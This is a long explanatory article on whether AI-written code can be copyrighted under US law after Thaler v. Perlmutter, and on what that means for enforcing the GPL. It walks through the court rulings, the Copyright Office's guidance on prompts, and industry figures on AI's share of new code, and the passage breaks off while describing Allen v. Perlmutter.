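# Copyright in AI-generated code under US law after Thaler v. Perlmutter, and what it means for GPL-licensed projects

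## Copyright, software licences and the GPL: the basics

US copyright law gives authors control over the copying of their work, including computer programs. Free software, which anyone may use, study, change and pass on, depends on it. Many programmers release their code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone copy and change a program as long as whatever they distribute stays under the same terms. Those terms are binding because someone owns the copyright in the code. But AI systems now write a large part of new code, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to be protected by copyright. Whether and how the GPL applies to AI-written code depends on older rules, most of them in the Copyright Act of 1976.

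### How copyright arises

Section 102(a) of the Act protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression" (official text on govinfo). A work is fixed once it exists in a form stable enough for people to read or copy it later, so a programmer fixes code by saving it to a file. Source code, the text that programmers write and read, counts as a literary work because that statutory category covers anything expressed in words, numbers or other symbols, regardless of literary merit. Courts have extended the same protection to the compiled form that a computer runs.

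Under section 201, copyright belongs to the author from the moment a work is created, with no registration or fee required. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*, a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), likewise tells developers that they own their code as they write it. The main exception is that the law treats an employer as the author of what employees write on the job, so a software company owns its staff's code. Anyone else who holds a copyright got it from an author, directly or through earlier owners. A work without an author therefore has no first owner, and there is no copyright in it for anyone to sell or license.

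Section 106 gives the owner exclusive rights, and the ones that matter for software are the rights to copy the work, make derivative works from it and distribute copies to the public. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one. The statutory definition, which the textbook chapter *Copyrightable Subject Matter and the Requirements of Originality and Fixation* reprints, includes translations, abridgments and "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". An existing program with a substantial new feature added will usually qualify, and so will a program translated from one programming language into another. Whoever makes a derivative work with permission owns the part they added but gains no rights over the original.

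The originality requirement is easy to meet. In the leading case, *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), Rural, a small Kansas telephone company, published a directory of its subscribers, and Feist copied listings from it into a larger regional directory. The copying was clear because Feist's directory included fictitious subscribers that Rural had planted in its own. The Supreme Court still ruled against Rural. It held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Rural's alphabetical list of names and numbers lacked even that, and the labour of collecting them did not make it original.

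Most programs longer than a few lines easily meet this standard. But effort, expense and usefulness do not make anyone an author, so spending hours getting an AI system to produce working code does not by itself create a copyright.

Even when a program is original, copyright protects only its expression, the particular form that its author gave to an idea. Section 102(b) excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection. *Requirements for Copyrightability under the 1976 Act*, a casebook chapter, describes this as a negative definition because it excludes such matter even if it meets every other requirement. FSFE uses *The Lion King* to illustrate the distinction. Anybody may make a film in which lions loosely act out *Hamlet*, but they may not copy Disney's film. In software, the idea might be a way of sorting a list by repeatedly splitting it in half.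 Any programmer may use the method, but the code one programmer writes for it, including the choices of structure and order, may belong to that programmer. The boundary is harder to draw in code than in film because code must perform a function. There may be only a few sensible ways to write a given step, and code dictated by its function contains little or no expression that copyright can protect.

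This matters for AI because copyright does not protect ideas, and FSFE observes that someone who asks an AI system for a program may supply only the idea and leave the expression to the system.

Material that no copyright covers is in the public domain, and anyone may copy, change or sell it without permission. Some works enter the public domain when their copyright expires, but hardly any software is old enough, because copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or generally for 95 years from publication where an employer counts as the author. Other works never qualified for copyright, such as the listings in *Feist* or the code that federal employees write as part of their duties. Code with no author would also be in the public domain from the start.

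Registration records a copyright claim with the US Copyright Office. The copyright exists before registration, but the owner of a US work generally has to register before suing for infringement.

### Licences and the GPL's bargain

Since the exclusive rights arise automatically, sharing software is illegal by default, as FSFE points out. A programmer who posts code on a public website without a licence has generally not allowed visitors to build it into their own products. A licence is permission from the copyright owner to do things that would otherwise infringe the copyright, and the owner may attach conditions to it.

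Free-software licences all give broad permission, but their conditions differ. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and licence text with the code. A company can change an MIT-licensed program and sell the result as a closed product without showing anyone the source code. Copyleft licences prevent this by requiring anyone who distributes the work, changed or unchanged, to keep it under the same terms, so that each recipient has the same freedom to copy and change it.

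The GPL is the best-known copyleft licence for software. The programmer Richard Stallman wrote the first version in 1989, and versions 2 (1991) and 3 (2007) are in use today. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and on every Android phone, is under version 2. Under the GPL, anyone may run, study, copy and change the program, and may charge for copies. Anyone who passes on copies, changed or unchanged, must give the recipients the same permissions and access to the source code.

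Suppose a company that makes home routers takes a GPL program for managing network traffic, adds a feature that gives video calls priority, and sells routers with the modified program inside. The company doesn't have to pay for the program. But each router contains a copy, so the company must license the whole modified program under the GPL, including its own feature, and make the source code available to customers. A customer may then fix a bug in the video feature, move it to a rival's router or publish the whole program. If the company had run the modified program only on its own office network, it would not have had to license its feature to anyone or share the source code. If the original program had been under the MIT licence, the company could have sold the routers and kept the feature's source code secret.

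A company that ignores the conditions has no permission to distribute, and the owners of the original program can sue it for infringement. The programmers can enforce the conditions this way only because the company needs something they own.

If nobody owns the copyright in the program, the company needs no permission and has no reason to accept the GPL's conditions, even though the licence text may still appear in every file. FSFE states that no one can apply licence terms of any kind, including copyleft terms, to software in the public domain. This matters less to a permissive project, which loses mainly the requirement to keep notices, than to a copyleft project, which chose its licence to keep distributed derivatives under the same terms and can no longer require that.

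### How people write code with AI

How often that situation could arise depends on how programmers use AI systems. The oldest common method is completion, in which the system proposes the rest of the line or the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts, edits or ignores the proposal. GitHub's Copilot made this method popular from 2021.

A programmer using a chatbot instead describes a piece of code in ordinary language and copies the answer into a file, with or without changes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates this way of working among its staff to 2023–2025.

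Coding agents go further by planning, writing, running and correcting code over many steps with little human input. GitHub and Google opened their agents to the public within a day of each other in May 2025, according to *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of AI-written changes in public projects. Anthropic's engineers now give agents hours of work at a time, and those agents pass parts of it to other agents.

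The person's share of the expression tends to shrink from one method to the next. A programmer who accepts completions still writes much of the text and decides line by line what to include. A programmer who gives an agent a one-sentence goal may not see the code until it is finished, and may not read all of it even then.

The highest figures for AI's share of new code come from AI companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and that its engineers direct and review this code instead of typing it. Both companies sell AI coding tools and neither is a typical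 employer of programmers, so I would not assume that these figures apply to the rest of the industry.

Surveys cover a wider population and put the AI-written share of code at about half. The legal scholar Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, cites a figure of around 50% from DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). DX, which measures software teams' productivity, collected developers' own estimates at more than 400 companies. The average for April to June 2026 was 51.9%, against 27.4% in the previous quarter's analysis. DX counts AI-generated code that nobody substantially rewrote, and it treats the answers as estimates of how much work people delegate, which is a looser measure than a count of lines.

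*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a separate survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, gives a similar result. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers about their previous month's code. On average, they reported that agents had written about 47% of it entirely, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. (The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Around 22% of developers get more than four-fifths of their code from agents, while programmers who work mainly in C and C++ still write 38% of theirs by hand. The Linux kernel is mostly in C, so the industry average may overstate how much agents are used to write some of the most important GPL code.

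EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) concludes that no one has yet measured AI's share of new code across the industry. That seems right, since the available numbers are either companies' counts of their own code or developers' estimates of theirs.

Public projects provide more direct evidence of AI use because their change histories are open. *Agent or Human?* covers 7.8 million commits (recorded sets of changes) in 1,226 repositories. In 906 of those repositories, 141,034 commits carried the signature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is a line naming Claude as co-author. These commits had a median length of 60 lines, enough to contain a fair amount of expression. The count probably understates AI use, since commits without a signature may still contain AI-generated material, and the study left out OpenAI's Codex because its search rules could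 not identify Codex commits.

None of these measurements uses copyright law's test for authorship. A developer who wrote a detailed design, rejected three drafts and rearranged the fourth might still tell JetBrains that an agent wrote all the code, but that answer doesn't settle whether the developer's work counts as authorship. *US copyright law and AI*, an unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, notes that *Thaler* left open how much human involvement AI-assisted work needs for copyright protection.

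Even if AI output has no copyright, the software industry is not entirely in the public domain. Guadamuz, who doubts the popular view that AI output has no copyright, remarks that it would put one of the world's most profitable industries there. But the figures cover only new code, which adds to decades of code written by people, and much of the new code is AI-assisted work whose human part may have protection. Still, losing copyleft for even a quarter of new code would matter a great deal.

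Suppose a coding agent wrote the traffic program from a two-line request, and the person who made the request published it under the GPL. The router company copies the program, adds its feature, sells its routers and refuses to hand over the source code. If the program has no author, it is unclear who can license it.

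## What the court decided in Thaler v. Perlmutter

On 18 March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 130 F.4th 1039, a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit) held unanimously that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. The case was about a picture, but the rule applies to programs too. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when a person and a machine both contribute.

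### The application and the refusals

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. It produced a picture, which he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and he applied to register the copyright. On the form he named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner. He described the picture as "created autonomously by machine" and gave "ownership of the machine" as the reason the copyright had passed to him. Sources disagree on the date of the application, though the difference did not affect the case. The D.C. Circuit gives May 2019, while Thaler's own lawyer and the Copyright Office's final decision, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, give November 2018.

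The Office refused to register the picture in August 2019 because no human being had created it. Applicants can ask the Office to reconsider twice, and Thaler did. Both times he agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but argued that requiring a human author was unconstitutional and unsupported by statute or case law. The Office refused again in March 2020, and its Review Board, which makes the Office's final decisions, did the same in February 2022. The Board said that Thaler had neither offered evidence of a human author nor persuaded it to depart from a century of copyright law. It declined to say how much human involvement would have been enough, since he had not relied on any.

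Thaler then sued in the federal district court in Washington. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the facts the agency had, which here were Thaler's own statements. In court he instead said that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", that he controlled it entirely and that it operated only at his direction. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), Judge Beryl Howell ruled that this contradicted what he had told the Office and came too late. The only question left was whether a picture that a computer generated with no human involvement could have a copyright, and Howell held that it could not.

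Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and traced it to *Burrow-Giles Lithographic v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph. The defendant argued that a photograph has no author because a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it. The Court disagreed because the photographer had imagined the picture, then posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Howell concluded that copyright adapts to new tools as long as a person keeps creative control over the result. The Copyright Act of 1909 had let only a "person" secure a copyright, and Howell found no sign that Congress meant to change this when it replaced that act in 1976.

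### Why an author has to be human

The D.C. Circuit reached the same result by interpreting the 1976 Act. The Act gives copyright to "authors" but doesn't define the word, so Judge Patricia Millett, who wrote the opinion, considered whether the Act's other provisions for authors would make sense if the author were a machine.

The court reasoned that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if the author is a human being. The author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and a machine cannot own property. Copyright normally lasts for a term tied to the author's lifespan, which a machine does not have. When an author dies, the right to cancel certain earlier transfers passes to the author's widow or widower, children or grandchildren, and a machine has no family. An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document, which a machine cannot do. The Act protects unpublished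 works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither. Two people who create a joint work must intend to merge their contributions, but machines, Judge Millett wrote, "do not intend anything". Where the Act mentions machines or computer programs, it treats them as tools that people own, use and repair.

Each of these provisions is weak evidence alone. Plenty of authors have no children or fixed address, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books even though the law then barred them from owning property. Millett gave that last example herself and said the court was not treating any one provision as a necessary condition of authorship. She argued that the Act as a whole makes much more sense if authors are human. Building an AI system that could sign documents, or passing a state law that let one own property, would therefore not rebut her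 argument.

The court's other main argument was historical. If a word has a settled meaning when Congress uses it in a statute, courts infer that Congress adopted that meaning. Millett found the settled meaning of "author" in the practice of the Copyright Office. In 1966 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, reported to Congress that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship. The Register wrote that the crucial question was who had conceived and carried out the traditional elements of authorship, such as literary expression or the selection and arrangement of material: a person using the computer as an "assisting instrument", or the machine itself. In 1973 the Office wrote into its manual for examiners that a work must owe its origin to a human agent.

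In 1974, Congress also sought outside advice by creating the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), whose tasks included studying works that people make with computers. CONTU's *Final Report* concluded that there was no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship. It described the computer as an "inert instrument" that, like a camera or a typewriter, can do only what someone directs it to do.

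CONTU published this report in 1978, two years after Congress passed the Act, which complicates the court's reliance on it. Millett wrote that the report reflected what people already thought in 1976. In the published summaries of CONTU's meetings before the Act passed, no member suggested that a computer could be an author. Congress also did not change the authorship provisions when it amended the Act in 1980 in response to the report.

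The CONTU commissioners had in mind machines very different from modern coding agents. They noted that artificial intelligence able to create works independently had "not yet come to pass", and they had received advice, citing the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, that it was too speculative to consider. So CONTU is good evidence of what Congress understood by "author" in 1976, which is how the D.C. Circuit used it, but much weaker evidence about who, if anyone, is the author of code that a modern agent writes from a short request.

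That limit matters because programmers might want to quote CONTU's statement that the "obvious" author of a work made with a computer is the person who employs the computer. CONTU based this on the premise that the machine does only what its user directs, but a coding agent makes many choices that its user never considered. CONTU also required at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced. The commissioners treated authorship of a program as entirely separate from authorship of what someone makes with it, so writing the software behind an AI system would not by itself make a company the author of the system's output.

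Other appeals courts had already rejected non-human authors, in cases that did not involve computers. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit denied copyright in a living garden. A person had planned the initial arrangement of the plants, but natural forces shaped the garden, and the court said that authors of copyrightable works must be human. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a crested macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. The court decided only that the Act gives animals no right to sue, but it relied on some of the words, such as "widow" and "children", that Millett later used.

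*Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), also from the Ninth Circuit, is the case most favourable to people who work with AI. Both sides accepted that celestial beings had dictated the book. The court said that copyright law was not meant to protect the creations of divine beings and that some human creativity was necessary. It found enough because people had chosen the questions they put to the beings and had selected and arranged the answers. Choosing those questions resembles prompting an AI, but the court upheld the copyright because of what people had contributed, which does not mean that they owned every sentence they received in reply.

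### Thaler's arguments and the court's replies

Thaler began with the ordinary meaning of "author". He cited a 2023 dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something", which could include a machine. Millett replied that courts interpret a word in its statutory context. If "machine" replaced "author" throughout the Act, its provisions would refer to a machine's widow and a machine's nationality.

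Thaler's argument from works made for hire was more serious, because the rule that makes a company the author of its employees' code already treats some non-humans as authors. He said this proved that authors need not be human. He also said that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of its picture.

The Review Board and both courts rejected the employee theory. The Board pointed out that making a work for hire requires either an employment relationship or a written agreement, and a machine cannot enter into a contract. Howell had a more basic objection. The rule determines who owns a copyright, so it cannot help when there is no copyright to own. The D.C. Circuit agreed that a work made for hire must still be a work of authorship, which means that a human being has to create it in the first place. (A company whose employees use AI is in a different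 position, since those employees may have written part of the code themselves.)

A company can be an author under the work-made-for-hire rule, by which the employer is "considered the author". Millett read this wording as moving the rights instantly from the human creator to the employer. She added that Congress had been careful never to use "author" by itself for a non-human.

In *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott (2026), cited an apparent counterexample, the Act's definition of a "United States work", which refers to authors that are "legal entities" with headquarters in the United States. He also cited the definition of an anonymous work as one of which "no natural person is identified as author".

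The first example weakens Millett's claim about how carefully Congress chose its words, but it does little else for Thaler, because a company can be a legal entity and an author under the work-made-for-hire rule while human employees create the work. The second is easier to explain, since a pamphlet whose writer withholds their name is an anonymous work that still has a human author. Neither definition suggests that Congress had machines in mind.

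Thaler also made a policy argument that denying copyright to AI output would give people less reason to build and use creative AI systems. Millett replied that the purpose of copyright is to benefit the public by encouraging people to create, and that machines do not respond to economic incentives. She allowed that this might change one day, mentioning Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and said that Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such machines when they arrived. People could still seek copyright in works that they make with AI's help.

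This last reply depends on how much protection those people get. If copyright requires a great deal of human work, it may offer little incentive to someone who mostly delegates to AI. The court did not need to measure that incentive, because it regarded the whole argument as one for Congress.

### What the court left open

The court held that the Copyright Act requires every eligible work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". A work whose sole author is a machine therefore has no copyright, whether or not anyone tries to register it.

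The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution requires a human author, because it empowers Congress to grant exclusive rights to "Authors". The court declined to decide this because the statute had already settled the case. If the Constitution does not require a human author, Congress could use its copyright power to amend the Copyright Act to cover machine-made works.

The court also did not decide whether making and using the Creativity Machine made Thaler himself the author. Howell had found that he gave up this argument by not raising it before the Copyright Office. His opening brief on appeal challenged that finding in a single sentence, which the D.C. Circuit considered too little to keep the argument alive. Thaler has never accepted that he gave it up. According to Abbott, he had disclaimed only "traditional" authorship and had told the Office that he was the system's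 user and programmer. This objection has some merit, since the broader statement that no human made any creative contribution was the Office's paraphrase. But Thaler had named the machine as the author and had twice confirmed that it generated the picture autonomously. Because he had designed the case to test whether a machine could be an author, he could not easily claim authorship himself once that argument failed.

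The court did not decide how much a person may leave to the machine, which is the issue of most interest to programmers. Millett noted that the Office had refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, even though the applicant was human, and that some people disagreed with such decisions. She called those disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had claimed no human author at all.

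Millett wrote that the human-authorship requirement does not prevent copyright in work "made by or with the assistance of artificial intelligence". It requires only that the author be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence" and not the machine. This passage does not establish that anyone who operates a coding agent is the author of its code. The court was answering Thaler's complaint that the rule would leave AI-assisted work unprotected, and it did not say how much someone operating an AI system must do to be an author. The passage was also unnecessary to the result, so it does not bind later courts.

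Suppose the person who had a coding agent write the traffic program from a two-line request applied to register the copyright. If they named the agent as sole author, *Thaler* would defeat the claim. If they named themselves, a court would have to decide whether two lines of instructions, together with whatever else they did, amounted to authorship, and *Thaler* gives no test for that.

### What the Supreme Court did

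The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and in October Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the formal request for review, Abbott argued that the Office was policing how people create. He said courts had protected photographs that owed much to luck, such as those taken by someone who happened to be in the right place at the right time. He argued that if Thaler had taken photographs at random all day, he would have been their author, so it made no sense to treat him differently for running an AI system. Abbott also warned that a ruling in a later case would come too late, because the Office's policy would already have held back AI in the creative industries during critical years.

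The government at first chose not to respond. The Court then asked it to, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026) page. Such a request usually means at least one justice wants to hear more. Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, filed the response in January 2026.

Sauer, Shumate and colleagues defended the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Act in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, but they also argued that the case mattered less than Thaler claimed. Because Thaler had disavowed any creative control over the picture, the case raised only whether a machine can itself be an author, not what they called the "broader question" of works that people create using AI. They said the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025, and more since. Nobody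 in the photograph cases had named the camera as the author. No other appeals court had disagreed with the D.C. Circuit, and a conflict between appeals courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

The federal government, which won the case, told the Supreme Court that the decision leaves open when a person who uses AI can be an author. Anyone who cites *Thaler* to argue that all code written with AI is in the public domain is claiming more than the government did.

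Abbott answered that the Court should not wait years for appeals courts to disagree. Outside groups also urged it to take the case, and IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reported that the calls for clarity came from both sides of the debate. On 2 March 2026 the Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

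The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and did not rule on whether AI-generated works can be copyrighted, although many people have since repeated that it held they cannot. The Court turns down nearly all the cases brought to it, often for reasons unrelated to whether the lower court was right. Justices who think a decision is wrong may still prefer to wait for a case with better facts. The copyright blog TechnoLlama, correcting reports of the denial, explained that a denial expresses neither agreement nor disagreement and sets no national precedent. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) likewise says that the denial leaves the D.C. Circuit's opinion standing and that the Supreme Court has not addressed it.

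The denial ended Thaler's claim to this picture in the United States. He has made a similar claim in India, where the Delhi High Court is to examine whether an AI system can be an author, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

For everyone else, the effect of the ruling depends on where a dispute arises. Supreme Court decisions on federal law apply nationwide, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Courts of Appeals* explains, but each regional appeals court binds only the courts below it and its own later panels. The D.C. Circuit's decision therefore binds the federal trial court in Washington, where applicants can challenge the Copyright Office's refusals. It does not bind courts in Colorado, where the artist Jason Allen brought *Allen v. Perlmutter* over an image he made with AI, or in California, where many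 software companies have their headquarters.

Suppose the programmer sues the router company in California, and the company replies that the traffic program has no author. The judge may find *Thaler* persuasive but does not have to follow it. The judge would probably still agree that a machine cannot be an author, because *Urantia*, a Ninth Circuit decision that does bind courts in California, already required some human creativity. The parties would more likely dispute what the programmer had contributed.

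## How much a person must contribute to be an author

The outcome of the dispute between the programmer and the router company would depend on how much of the program's expression the programmer controlled. The Copyright Office applies that test to everything people make with AI and derives it from cases about cameras, sculptors and printers. By mid-2026, no US court had applied it to someone who wrote prompts, the instructions given to an AI system.

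### Tools and helpers before AI

An author doesn't have to carry out every step in person. In *Burrow-Giles*, the 1884 case on photographs, the Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". Napoleon Sarony's choices of pose, costume and light were enough to make him the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde.

The decision did not make everything in every photograph protectable. *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office's brief in a pending case about an AI-generated picture, cites two later rulings. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), the Tenth Circuit explained that copyright covers a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's own decisions. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), the First Circuit held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside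 a church did not extend to their pose, their clothes or the church.

When the helper is a person, courts ask who turned the idea into expression. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a homeless advocacy group commissioned the sculptor Earl Reid to make a modern Nativity scene, and both later claimed the copyright. The Supreme Court said that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". It held that the sculpture was not a work made for hire, so the group could not claim authorship as Reid's employer. But Battat (2026) points out in *A 'Slippery Business'* that the Court did not clearly answer whether instructions alone can make someone an author. The Court left the question of joint authorship to the trial court, whose judgment named Reid as the sole author.

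Two appeals courts ruled more directly on whether giving instructions makes someone an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that a software customer's employee was not an author of the program. She had told the programmers what it should do and how it should sort data, but she wrote no code and knew no programming language. The Eleventh Circuit reached the same result in *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990) for a builder who had supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

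*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) reached the opposite result. Andrien had assembled a series of maps and taken them to a printing firm, which combined them into one. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author even though the printer physically made the map. He had directed its preparation in specific detail, and the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The court added that the helper's part must be "rote or mechanical transcription" that requires no intellectual modification.

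Software that types up dictation resembles the printer, who had almost nothing left to decide. A system that writes a poem from a one-line request is much more like the programmers in *S.O.S.*, who decided nearly everything about the code.

### Why the Copyright Office says prompts are not enough

The Office first applied these principles to modern AI systems in its March 2023 registration guidance, which compared prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, so that person has not written the poem.

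The U.S. Copyright Office published a longer analysis in January 2025, after an inquiry that drew more than 10,000 comments. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that existing law could deal with AI without changes by Congress. It also concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors.

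The Office reasoned that prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that users do not control how the system turns those ideas into expression. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) notes that the Office ran its own experiments and pointed out that identical prompts can produce different outputs. Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) says the lack of control is even clearer when a system rewrites the user's prompt before acting on it.

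Newstex's *Copyright and artificial intelligence part 2* describes an experiment in which Copyright Office staff gave Google's Gemini a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat. As requested, the cat wore glasses, smoked a pipe and read a newspaper, but Gemini left out the detailed wooden setting and added a human hand holding the newspaper. One picture from one system doesn't prove much about prompts in general, and a critic of the Office could point out that Gemini followed most of the instructions.

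The Office takes the same view of people who write hundreds of prompts. It compares revising and rerunning a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, because the person gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. The effort doesn't make someone an author, since *Feist* rejected labour as a basis for copyright. Choosing the best result doesn't either, because the Office does not regard picking a single output as a creative act, according to Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs*. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* adds that the Office rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that people become authors of an output by accepting it as their own.

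The Copyright Office accepts that a work can have an author even if chance played some part in it, because authorship depends on how much a person controlled, not whether they could predict the result. Its view of prompts depends on the technology, and HHR Art Law observes that the Office's report leaves room for a different answer in the future.

### What people can own in AI-assisted work

People do not lose copyright in their work just because they used AI. Photographers keep the copyright in a picture they sharpen with AI, and songwriters keep the copyright in a song they write themselves after asking a chatbot for themes. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* lists similar examples from the Office's report.

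A person can also own part of a work that contains AI-generated material. If an artist draws a picture by hand and has an AI system enhance it, the artist owns the parts of the drawing that are still perceptible in the output. Someone who edits an output owns any changes creative enough to count as authorship. Someone who creatively selects and arranges AI-generated pieces owns the selection and arrangement, but not the pieces.

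The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows how little the last of these can cover. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator, by trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office registered the book without knowing this, and when it found out, it replaced the registration with a narrower one. The new registration covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the text and pictures, but not the individual pictures, although the Office said that creative edits to them could qualify. Anyone may therefore print an unedited picture on a T-shirt, but reprinting the whole book would infringe the copyright.

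In January 2025 the Office accepted the same kind of claim for a single picture, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, repeatedly marked areas of an image, had the software generate new content for them and chose which results to keep. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, but not the material itself. This is consistent with the Office's view that picking one finished output is not authorship, because Keirsey made many choices and combined the results in one composition.

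The number of registered works that contain AI-generated material grew from hundreds in January 2025 to thousands a year later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's brief. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that there were more than 7,000. That figure needs confirmation because the same report gives the wrong date for the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Thaler*. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, so even 7,000 over three years would be a very small share.

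These registrations show that the Office does not reject works merely because AI helped to make them. They cover what the human authors contributed, so they don't establish that anyone owns the rest, although people sometimes cite them as proof that AI output can have a copyright.

### The duty to disclaim AI-generated material

Applicants must tell the Copyright Office if a work contains more than a trivial (*de minimis*) amount of AI-generated material, and must exclude that material from their claim. The Office has not set a percentage for what counts as trivial, and it has long applied the same disclosure and exclusion rule to other material that applicants cannot claim. For example, a publisher who adds illustrations to a public-domain novel must exclude the novel's text.

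For the disclaimer, applicants need only briefly describe what they wrote and what they are excluding. They don't have to list their tools or estimate how much of the work each one produced.

The Office requires this disclaimer because a registration certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and that the stated facts are true. If applicants could claim everything, defendants would have to disprove ownership of material that never had an author. An applicant who leaves out the disclaimer can also lose the registration. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. A disclaimer does not affect the copyright in what the applicant did create, because that copyright exists with or without registration.

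### How much weight courts give the Office's view

The Office's report is not binding law. Courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires courts to interpret statutes for themselves. An agency's interpretation may still persuade a judge, and courts generally respect an agency's findings of fact.

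How much courts defer to the Office therefore depends on whether authorship is a question of fact or of law. Battat argues that it is a mixed question, but mostly one of law. What a person did, such as how detailed their prompts were and how much they changed the output, is a question of fact, but whether that was enough to make them an author is a question of law. On this view, a court could accept the Office's account of how someone made a picture and still set a lower threshold for authorship.

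The U.S. Copyright Office argues for more deference. It says that the legal standard is already settled and that it merely applies the standard to the facts of each application, so courts should overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary, unsupported by the evidence or contrary to law. This argument works only if the standard is settled. If an applicant argues that the Office demands more control than the Copyright Act requires, they disagree about what the Act means, and under *Loper Bright* the court decides that question.

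According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025), professors who supported Thaler in the Supreme Court called the standard unworkable and complained that no US case had yet granted copyright in AI-generated work despite substantial human contribution. The lack of such rulings is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any cases involving substantial human contribution had reached a court, and Thaler's was not one of them.

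### Allen v. Perlmutter

*Allen v. Perlmutter* could produce the first court ruling on whether prompting an AI is authorship. In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. That September he applied to register it, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The prize had made national news, so the Copyright Office learned that he had used Midjourney and asked him how.

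Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. He would not show them to the Office because he thought doing so could be like explaining a magic trick, but he described what they covered, including the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and era. Midjourney generated a grid of four images for each prompt. Allen also used a feature that generates four variations on a chosen image, and he eventually accepted one result. He then enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI program.

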